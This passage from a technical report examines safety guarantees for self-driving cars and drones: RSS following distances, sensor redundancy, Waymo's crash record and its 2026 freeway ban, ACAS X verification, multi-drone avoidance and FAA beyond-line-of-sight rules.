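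### How often people crash

A planner's risk limit applies to one vehicle, so it should be compared with the number of vehicles in crashes. According to the US road-safety agency's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (NHTSA, 2026), Americans drove 3,294 billion miles in 2024, and 10.9 million vehicles were in police-reported crashes, or one every 301,000 miles. The stricter limit is better than human driving by this measure. Measured by the number of crashes, which was 6.18 million, or one every 533,000 miles, even the stricter limit would be worse than human driving. The number of crashes is lower because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

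| Outcome, US, 2024 | Miles per vehicle involved | Risk per ten-mile trip |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash, including unreported ones | 141,000 | 0.0071% |
| Police-reported crash | 301,000 | 0.0033% |
| Crash with an injury or death | 1.05 million | 0.00095% |
| Fatal crash | 59 million | 0.000017% |

The first row uses the National Safety Council's own estimate, which is the fairest comparison for a proof in which any contact counts as a collision. The 0.26% limit is about 37 times that estimate, and the 0.0022% limit is less than a third of it.

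Human driving is also getting safer. There were 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.10 for 2025. The estimate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, or one death every 98 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. A limit on collision probability can't be compared directly with these death rates, because a scraped bumper and a pedestrian's death both count as collisions.

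Axelrod and colleagues did not propose their two figures for cars. Both come from small simulated scenes, and the result depends heavily on what counts as a trip. If the 0.0022% limit applied to every 100 m of road, the limit on collision risk for a ten-mile trip would be about 0.35%, and the car could have a collision every 2,800 miles. The one-in-a-million limit for the simulated truck's 25-second task allows a collision every 208,000 miles if the truck averages 30 mph. All these figures are upper limits, and planners such as RADIUS crashed far less often than their limits allowed.

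### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) uses worst-case assumptions about other drivers instead of a risk limit. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS more as a way of breaking safety down into checkable conditions than as a way of driving.

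The simplest condition is the distance to the car in front. Suppose the front car, at speed $v_f$, brakes as hard as a car can, at a rate $b_{\max}$. The rear car, at speed $v_r$, takes a time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at a rate $a$ during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$. The rear car stops in time if the gap is at least

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

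The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. If the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car has to brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder.

Take two cars at 30 m/s (67 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and a front car that can brake at 8 m/s². If the rear car commits to braking at 4 m/s² or more, it covers 15 + 0.25 + 120 = 135 m before it stops. The front car covers 56 m, so the gap has to be 79 m. The result is very sensitive to the braking rate:

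| Braking the rear car commits to | Required gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 79 m | 2.6 |
| 6 m/s² | 39 m | 1.3 |
| 8 m/s² | 19 m | 0.6 |

All three rows are equally provable. With cars 5 m long, a lane carries about 1,300 cars an hour at the first setting and about 2,450 at the second, so there is pressure to assume strong brakes. The assumption about the front car can also fail. If the front car runs into a stationary truck, it stops much faster than any brakes would allow, and the rear car needs its full stopping distance. A rear car with a 79 m gap can still avoid the pile-up by braking at 8 m/s², which stops it in about 75 m, but a car following at 19 m will crash because its gap was already based on braking that hard.

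*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proves that there are no collisions along the lane. The proof does not cover sideways movement. The paper also converts the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, so the same rules can be run in a simulator.

### Not causing a crash

RSS has similar rules for cutting in, right of way and places with a limited view. A car that follows them should never cause a crash, but it may still be in one, for example if another car hits it from behind at a red light. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) explains that there would be no accidents if all cars followed the rules. It adds that RSS draws a line between assertive and aggressive driving, and that where the line belongs depends on what a society accepts. The braking rates in the table are an example. Like passive safety, RSS doesn't limit how often others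 hit the car, but unlike passive safety, it allows a blameless car to be moving when the collision happens.

### When the car misjudges the gap

The distance formula needs the true speeds and the true gap. If the front car is doing 29 m/s and the sensors report 30, the formula gives a gap that is 3.7 m too short.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately from driving. They count a sensing error only if it changes whether the car treats its situation as dangerous. The error is a "miss" if the car treats a dangerous situation as safe, and a "ghost" if the car brakes for a danger that isn't there. As in a perception contract, the tolerable error depends on the situation.

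Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues proposed PURSS in 2020 as a way to account for perceptual uncertainty in RSS. The car works with a set of possible situations that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and takes only actions that RSS allows in all of them. This applies the idea of a shadow to traffic situations instead of crates. Suppose the errors in the gap and the front car's speed are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 m and 0.5 m/s. Limiting the chance that the set excludes the true situation to one in a million then adds about 10 m to the 79 m safe distance, though this margin, like any other, doesn't cover a missed detection.

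### Do two sensors multiply?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want self-driving cars to cause at most one death per billion hours of driving. For human drivers they use a round figure of one per million hours, though at 30 mph the current US rate is closer to one per three million. They conclude that road testing can't establish the rate they want, because a billion hours at 30 mph is 30 billion miles and every software change would in principle restart the count. RSS covers the driving decisions by proof, but it doesn't cover the sensing.

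For the sensing they rely on redundancy. If a camera system misses a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours, a radar system does the same, and the two fail independently, both fail together once in 100 million hours:

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$$

Testing each system separately takes far fewer hours than testing the pair together. If a system runs for 30,000 hours without failing, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below $10^{-4}$ per hour. Testing the pair directly for a failure rate below $10^{-8}$ per hour, at the same confidence, would take 300 million hours without a failure, or 9 billion miles at 30 mph.

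Now suppose that some single cause, such as dense spray from a truck, disables both systems once in a million hours.

| Each system's own failure rate | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $1.01 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-10}$ | $1.0001 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The shared cause makes joint failures about 100 times more frequent than multiplying the two failure rates suggests, and better sensors hardly help. At 30 mph, a joint failure happens once every 30 million miles, about twice as often as an American vehicle is in a fatal crash. Not every joint failure would kill someone, but the safety margin implied by the multiplication is gone.

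Separate tests would not reveal this, because a cause that occurs once in a million hours will probably not turn up in 30,000, and it raises each system's own failure rate by only 1%. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence by letting the joint failure rate exceed the product of the separate rates by a constant factor, which would be about 100 in this example. But engineers would need to know that factor, and measuring it requires observing joint failures, which is the test the argument was supposed to avoid. They can test for shared causes, for example by driving in spray or into a low sun, but only for the ones they think of.

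Combining sensors can also increase false alarms. If the car brakes whenever either of two systems reports an obstacle, their miss rates multiply but their false-alarm rates add, so two systems with false-alarm rates of $10^{-4}$ each give a combined rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. With three independent systems and a majority vote, both kinds of error fall to about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, but the rate of errors from a shared cause remains $10^{-6}$.

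### What the driverless fleet has done so far

Counting real crashes avoids all these assumptions. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the US, has published a comparison of its cars with human drivers, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Its cars had about 183 crashes with injuries, 82% fewer than the 1,024 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had.

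The size of the reduction depends on the benchmark. Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The national human rate, from the table above, is 0.95, which would make Waymo only about 30% better. Waymo instead compares its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of streets in the same parts of the same cities, where the rate is 3.77. It also increases the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Both adjustments are reasonable, since dense city streets have more crashes per mile than the open road, but they account for much of the 82% reduction.

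The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published its own analysis in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the crash reports that companies file with the government and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of the cases. Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles up to 2024. That crash rate is 68% below the human rate, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Because the 68% figure rests on only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%, allowing for chance alone.

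IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. Averaging over cities or weather can hide poor results in a particular city or in fog.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two further limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the study period, and they often drive empty, so a crash can injure fewer people. In response to the point about empty cars, Waymo says that its analysis counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%. Airbags in its cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so empty seats probably explain little of the reduction.

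The breakdown by type of crash is where the data bear most directly on RSS:

| Injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Sideways contact | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. In a smaller data set, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into them from behind 40% less often. One would expect this pattern from cars that rarely cause a crash but can't prevent every crash that others cause. It doesn't show that RSS works, because the data don't show whether Waymo's software uses it.

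### Why a proof and a crash record can't stand in for each other

A crash record reflects all the errors that the proofs leave out, such as missed detections, shared sensor failures and wrong assumptions about brakes. No proof in this field could have established the 82% figure, because nobody has a correct model of all those errors.

But it takes many miles of driving to measure how often rare events happen. At the national rate, 271 million miles would put between four and five vehicles in fatal crashes. A fleet no better than human drivers would have two or fewer about 16% of the time, so two fatal crashes would be weak evidence of an improvement. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of deaths. Its total is less than 1% of the 30 billion miles that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind.

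The record also pools many versions of the software because, Waymo explains, splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. A new version with a serious fault in one manoeuvre could therefore drive for months before the pooled rate moved. A proof that the planner always keeps the RSS distance applies to the new version on its first day, if engineers check that the new code still meets the proof's conditions. The proof can also cover situations that have never occurred.

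A car with a bad driving record is dangerous, whatever anyone has proved about it. A good record supports a safety proof's assumptions only for the roads, weather and software it covers.

### Three cars in a closed lane

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". On 5 November, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports. In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back the traffic behind them. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the state reasoned that cars had also driven into construction zones on 18 May, and the restrictions and corrections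 that followed had not stopped it from happening again.

Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere in the US. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The halt was the company's second on freeways that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo said there was no collision and nobody was hurt, *Fortune* reported.

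Every definition of safety so far concerns collisions. A car that drives between two cones into an empty closed lane hits nothing, and its collision probability, given what it has detected, may be tiny. A closed lane is often emptier than the open one beside it, so a planner that minimises collision risk could choose it. The RSS distance doesn't prevent this either, since there is no car in front.

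Driving into a closure is dangerous because the road workers behind the cones rely on there being no traffic, so they step backwards without looking and reverse their machines. A planner that bases its predictions on ordinary pedestrians would badly underestimate the risk. The problem is clearer in a traffic break, where a patrol car keeps traffic away from something further on. A car can pass the patrol car with plenty of room on all sides and still defeat that purpose.

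Engineers could add the closure to the proof by treating the closed area as an obstacle with its own shadow. The certificate would then limit the probability of entering it. But the belief would have to include the fact that these cones close the lane, rather than mark its edge or shift it to the left. This has little to do with sensor noise. Even if the camera and the lidar (a laser scanner) both measure every cone to the centimetre, the car may still go the wrong way because the software misinterprets their measurements, and adding another sensor would not remove this shared cause of failure.

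The crash record didn't show this risk in advance, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets and wouldn't include an incursion without a collision anyway.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators increasingly want a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo says it uses its safety case to determine that a release carries no unreasonable risk. The argument divides up the possible hazards and gives acceptance criteria and test results for each. The crash record later provides a check on that argument.

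The United Nations' rules for vehicles, which many countries apply, come closest to the mathematics here. UN Regulation 157, from 2020, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways by themselves. It requires that the system cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For a slower car that cuts in, the original text defined "preventable" with a formula: the automated car must avoid the collision if, at the closing speed $v$ in metres per second, the time left is more than

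$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

At a closing speed of 12 m/s, the formula gives 1.35 seconds, or a gap of 16 m. A car that takes 0.35 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² would stop in that distance, so the formula closely resembles the one for the RSS distance. The manufacturer shows compliance with documents, an audit and tests. A broader UN regulation for automated driving, drafted for adoption in 2026, adds a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and reports from cars in service.

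China's trial scheme for highly automated cars, announced in November 2023, requires manufacturers to test the cars and assess their safety before putting them on public roads.

In the US, manufacturers traditionally certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The main federal tool for monitoring driverless cars is an order requiring companies to report crashes. IIHS criticises the order because it doesn't require them to report how many miles they drive. Crash rates can therefore be calculated only for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage. California requires a permit, and its DMV proposed rules in 2025 that would add a safety case to the application. The freeway restriction stays in place until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction.

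None of these rules requires a formal proof. A manufacturer may use one as evidence within a safety case, for instance to show that the planner always keeps the car a safe distance from the one in front. The manufacturer would also need evidence that the car detects the vehicle ahead, that the brakes achieve the assumed deceleration on a wet road, and that the software recognises a closed lane.

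## What the guarantees amount to for drones

Passive safety, Huang and colleagues' risk budget and the highway planner RADIUS all depend on the vehicle being able to stop. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in flight because its wings hold it up only while it moves through the air. Its contingency plan has to be to circle over one place or land.

Loitering and landing both take far more room than braking. A drone flying at 20 m/s and banking at 30 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 71 m. In a 10 m/s wind, the circle drifts by about 220 m per turn unless the drone corrects for it, and a planner that relies on loitering as a fallback has to certify all of that airspace. The battery limits how long a drone can loiter, so a risk budget also has to cover the landing, including the risk to people on the ground. Absolute safety would require an acceptable path to the ground at every moment,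 in case an information adversary or a broken camera cuts off the observations.

A quadrotor can hover, so passive safety is at least possible. But it needs power and working controls to stay where it is, and a gust can push it into something.

Moving in three dimensions gives a drone more ways around an obstacle, but its position error also has a third dimension. If the error has the same standard deviation in every direction, a 1% shadow has to extend 3.03 standard deviations beyond the obstacle in two dimensions and 3.37 in three.

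Weight limits a drone's choice of sensors. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, note that only large aircraft can carry and power the collision-avoidance equipment that airliners use. A small aircraft can instead receive the positions that other aircraft broadcast. To avoid aircraft that don't broadcast, a drone needs its own radar, camera or infrared sensor.

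### A table of advice, looked up once a second

The best-studied collision-avoidance system for aircraft is ACAS X, a family of designs led by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It includes ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xu for drones. Its predecessor, TCAS, extrapolates the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and assumes that the pilot responds after five seconds. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany because one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend when TCAS had told him to climb.

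ACAS X uses a probability for each way the aircraft might move and for each delay in the pilot's response. Engineers assign a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to an alert, with extra penalties for reversing or strengthening earlier advice. A computer works backwards from the moment of a possible collision and finds the advice with the lowest expected penalty in every state. In the 2012 version, this took about ten minutes and produced a table of about 300 MB. In flight, the system updates a probability distribution over the states of both aircraft once a second and uses it to look up the best advice in the table.

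Suppose the other aircraft, called the intruder, is at nearly the same height, and the belief gives a 60% probability that it will pass above. With some invented costs, the calculation looks like this:

| Where the intruder passes | Probability | Climb | Descend | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 60% | 60 | 5 | 15 |
| Below | 40% | 5 | 60 | 15 |
| Expected cost | | 38 | 27 | 15 |

The system waits for the next reading. If that reading raises the probability from 60% to 90%, the expected cost of descending falls to 10.5 and the pilot gets an instruction to descend. Kochenderfer and colleagues found this kind of delay in their optimised tables, and it surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years.

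The table comes from a Markov decision process, which is a POMDP without sensor noise. Its costs allow for unpredictable pilots but assume that the system will know the exact state from the next second on. Sensor noise is accounted for only in the belief at the moment of lookup. In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues had earlier used this simpler model for sensors that locate the intruder precisely, and a POMDP for other sensors.

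ACAS X weighs near-collisions against alerts and sets no limit on risk. If the penalty for a near-collision is 10,000 times the penalty for an alert, the table recommends an alert only where it lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than 0.01 percentage points. According to Flight Safety Foundation, engineers can change the result by adjusting the penalties, the belief, or the model of how the aircraft move.

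### The risk ratio

Aviation engineers measure such a system by its risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near-collision with the system})}{P(\text{near-collision without it})}$$

A near-collision is when two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. In simulations by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the risk ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X. For every 1,000 near-collisions without either system, there would be about 90 with TCAS and 48 with ACAS X, or 46% fewer. The paper gives the improvement as 47% in one place and 54% in another, but the 54% is the new ratio divided by the old one. ACAS X also gave 40% fewer alerts overall, but over a third more during approaches to parallel runways, which its model didn't include.

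The risk ratio is a form of average safety. It covers a whole encounter rather than a single moment, but averages over all the encounters in the simulation. An overall ratio of 0.048 could combine a ratio of 0.01 for the encounters that account for 95% of the original near-collisions with a ratio of 0.77 for the rest, where the system would reduce near-collisions by only 23%. The 48 remaining near-collisions may also include some that the system caused, by directing an aircraft into the intruder's path when it would otherwise have passed safely.

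The ratio also doesn't measure how often near-collisions happen. If an aircraft would have one every 100,000 hours without the system, a ratio of 0.048 means it would have one every 2.1 million hours with it. In airspace with ten times as many encounters, the same ratio would mean one every 210,000 hours.

### What the proof covers

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, compared the airliner version's table with a worst-case proof. For each piece of advice, they worked out a safe region, meaning the positions and speeds from which no near-collision can follow if the pilot obeys. They used a theorem prover to prove these regions correct.

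The proof has to hold for every way of obeying the advice. Suppose an intruder approaches head-on at the same height, and the advice is to climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more. The pilot has to accelerate upwards at a quarter of $g$, the acceleration of gravity, or harder, until the aircraft reaches that rate. The time it takes to get 100 ft above the intruder depends mostly on what the pilot does before starting to climb:

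| Pilot's response | Time to get 100 ft above |
|---|---|
| Climbs at once | 5.6 seconds |
| Flies level for five seconds, then climbs | 10.6 seconds |
| Accelerates downwards at $g/3$ for five seconds, then climbs | 30 seconds |

The version of the proof with a five-second delay allows the pilot to do any of these. At a closing speed of 800 ft per second, it therefore proves this advice safe only if the intruder is at least 4 nautical miles away.

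The proof also optimistically assumes that neither aircraft turns, that the intruder keeps a constant speed and has no collision-avoidance system of its own, and that ACAS X has exact positions and speeds for both aircraft. The proof therefore doesn't cover the belief over the intruder's position, which is how ACAS X deals with partial observability.

### Fifteen billion counterexamples

Jeannin and colleagues then checked the advice at all 648.6 billion points of the table. They counted a point as a counterexample if its advice was not provably safe but some other advice would have been. With a three-second delay, 15.2 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples. The other 97.7% include points where no advice was provably safe.

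In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 ft per minute. The intruder is 4,000 ft away and 1,200 ft higher, and is descending just as fast. Without any advice, the two aircraft would pass about 1,000 ft apart. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the intruder keeps descending, and about 20 seconds later the aircraft are within 70 ft vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem mainly to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the development team began to correct it.

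Many of the other counterexamples were less serious, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later, whereas the proof assumed that the pilot would follow the first advice forever. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore accepted advice that the system could still correct in time. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the delay and how hard the pilot might accelerate. In another 11 to 14 billion states, no advice met the proven conditions.

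None of these counts gives a probability of collision, because the table's points are closely spaced where the danger is greatest and many of them describe encounters that hardly ever happen. The checks also cover only the points. ACAS X interpolates between them, and the best advice in the middle of a cell can differ from the advice at every corner. The results are most useful as a list of situations to test and correct, which is how the ACAS X team used them.

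Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They modelled the encounter as a game in which the intruder may change its vertical speed or, in one version, its direction, within fixed limits. They proved that, from suitable starting states, the pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near-collision. This worst-case guarantee requires the pilot's aircraft to be agile enough to make up for anything the intruder does, which a slow delivery drone facing a light aeroplane may not be. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reorganises the original proof so that results carry over between different forms of the model, but the results still depend on assumptions such as the pilot's reaction time.

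### The version for drones

The proofs by Jeannin and colleagues don't carry over to ACAS Xu, because it can also tell a drone to turn. In *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems*, Stroeve and Kroon (2025) simulated ACAS Xu with two drones on crossing or head-on courses at 120 to 140 knots. The remote pilot's commands took effect after 1, 4 or 12 seconds. Two drones approaching head-on at 120 knots each get 1.5 km closer in 12 seconds.

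The simulated sensors had much larger errors than a depth camera in a storage hall. The standard deviation was 41 m for the distance to the intruder and 12 degrees for its direction. At 4,000 ft, an error of 12 degrees misplaces the intruder by over 800 ft, more than the 500 ft that defines a near-collision. The errors also changed very little from one step to the next, so the system could not quickly average them out.

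In these simulations the drones often came closer to each other than the "well clear" standard allows, and the results were sensitive to sensor errors and delays. Some drones also got stuck in a livelock, in which they repeatedly turned away from each other, turned back towards their destinations and met again, so they never arrived. A limit on collision probability does not rule out livelock, because the drones keep avoiding each other until their batteries run out.

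Stroeve and Kroon's own system, which plans whole routes, had neither problem. But it had a large advantage because the drones shared their planned routes and one planner chose all of their paths. It also used only the positions that the drones sent each other, so the 12-degree error affected only ACAS Xu. The comparison shows how much shared plans can help, but not how well the new system would avoid an intruder that shares neither its position nor its route.

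### Quadrotors that divide up the space

Small drones that fly close together can avoid each other without a lookup table. In *Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells*, Zhu, Brito and Alonso-Mora (2022) give each drone its own region of space, based on a Voronoi cell, which contains every point closer to that drone than to any other. They adjust the cell's boundaries for the uncertainty in each drone's position, then move them inwards by the drone's radius and a safety margin. For static obstacles, they place the boundary along the edge of a shadow.

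If the limit on the collision probability is δ, each of two drones has to stay on its own side of their shared boundary with probability $\sqrt{1-\delta}$. If the drones' errors are independent, both stay on their own sides with probability $1-\delta$. If the errors are dependent, the union bound still limits the collision risk to 3.02% when δ is 3%.

In the experiments, the limit was 3% and each drone had a safety radius of 30 cm. Zhu and colleagues tracked the drones with a motion-capture system and added noise with a standard deviation of 6 cm in each direction, which a Kalman filter reduced to about 4 cm. This gives a safety margin of 8.7 cm, so two drones have to keep their estimated centres at least 77 cm apart.

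Two quadrotors swapped places around two obstacles four times in an 8 m by 3.4 m room. In another test, three quadrotors flew between changing goals for two minutes. There were no collisions, and the drones' centres stayed at least 60 cm apart, as their safety radii required.

The demonstration succeeded, but it hardly tests the guarantee. Four swaps without a collision are compatible with a risk of up to 53% per swap. The 3% limit applies to each pair of drones at each time step, so the union bound allows a 60% risk for a one-second plan of 20 steps. Over two minutes at 20 steps a second, the limit would let each pair be too close at 72 steps on average, but the drones were never too close. Zhu and colleagues argue that the real risk of a plan is far below the bound and that frequent replanning makes a per-step limit reasonable. The first point is probably right, but replanning doesn't limit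 the total risk, as the example of the racing car with two curves showed.

In their simulations, the limit per step was only loosely related to how many robots collided. With up to 32 robots moving in a plane, limits of 5%, 10% and 20% produced no collisions. At 30%, when 32 robots had to cross to the opposite side, 69% of them collided. With 6 cm of noise, raising the limit from 20% to 30% only cuts the safety margin from 7.5 cm to 5.9 cm.

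The noise in all these tests was Gaussian and unbiased, as the method assumes, and the real flights were indoors, without wind. The method also depends on the drone being able to hover, because a drone slows down when the margins leave it with no region. A fixed-wing drone would stall if it slowed too much. Zhu and colleagues report that drones were rarely left without a region.

### Rules for flying beyond the operator's sight

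A drone flying out of its operator's sight needs a detect-and-avoid system, because the operator can't steer it away from other aircraft by eye. According to Stroeve and Kroon, the standards body RTCA has published performance requirements and test procedures for larger drones, those above 55 pounds (25 kg), and ACAS Xu has its own standard. These standards distinguish between staying well clear, which means changing course early, and avoiding a collision at the last moment.

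The US has no general rule yet for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, so operators need individual permission. The FAA proposed such a rule, known as Part 108, in August 2025 and has to issue the final version by 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under government review on 3 December.

The proposal would change the right-of-way rules so that, in some circumstances, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position has to give way to a drone. Exceptions include aircraft that are arriving at or leaving an airport, in the controlled airspace around larger airports, or over the most densely populated areas. In those cases the crewed aircraft wouldn't have to give way, so the drone would need to be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast.

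Elsewhere, the rule would make other pilots responsible for avoiding the drone when its receiver can't detect their aircraft, which is the hardest case for any proof. Passive orientation safety treats obstacles outside a robot's view the same way. But making pilots responsible doesn't limit the probability of a collision. They would have to spot a small drone by eye, and Kochenderfer and colleagues count the limits of visual avoidance among the causes of the collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, in which pilots failed to avoid much larger aircraft.

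The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed aircraft and drones will communicate and avoid each other. In October the FAA awarded $12 million for research, including work on detect-and-avoid systems, according to *FAA Awards $12 Million for BVLOS Drone Research* (Ryan, 2026).
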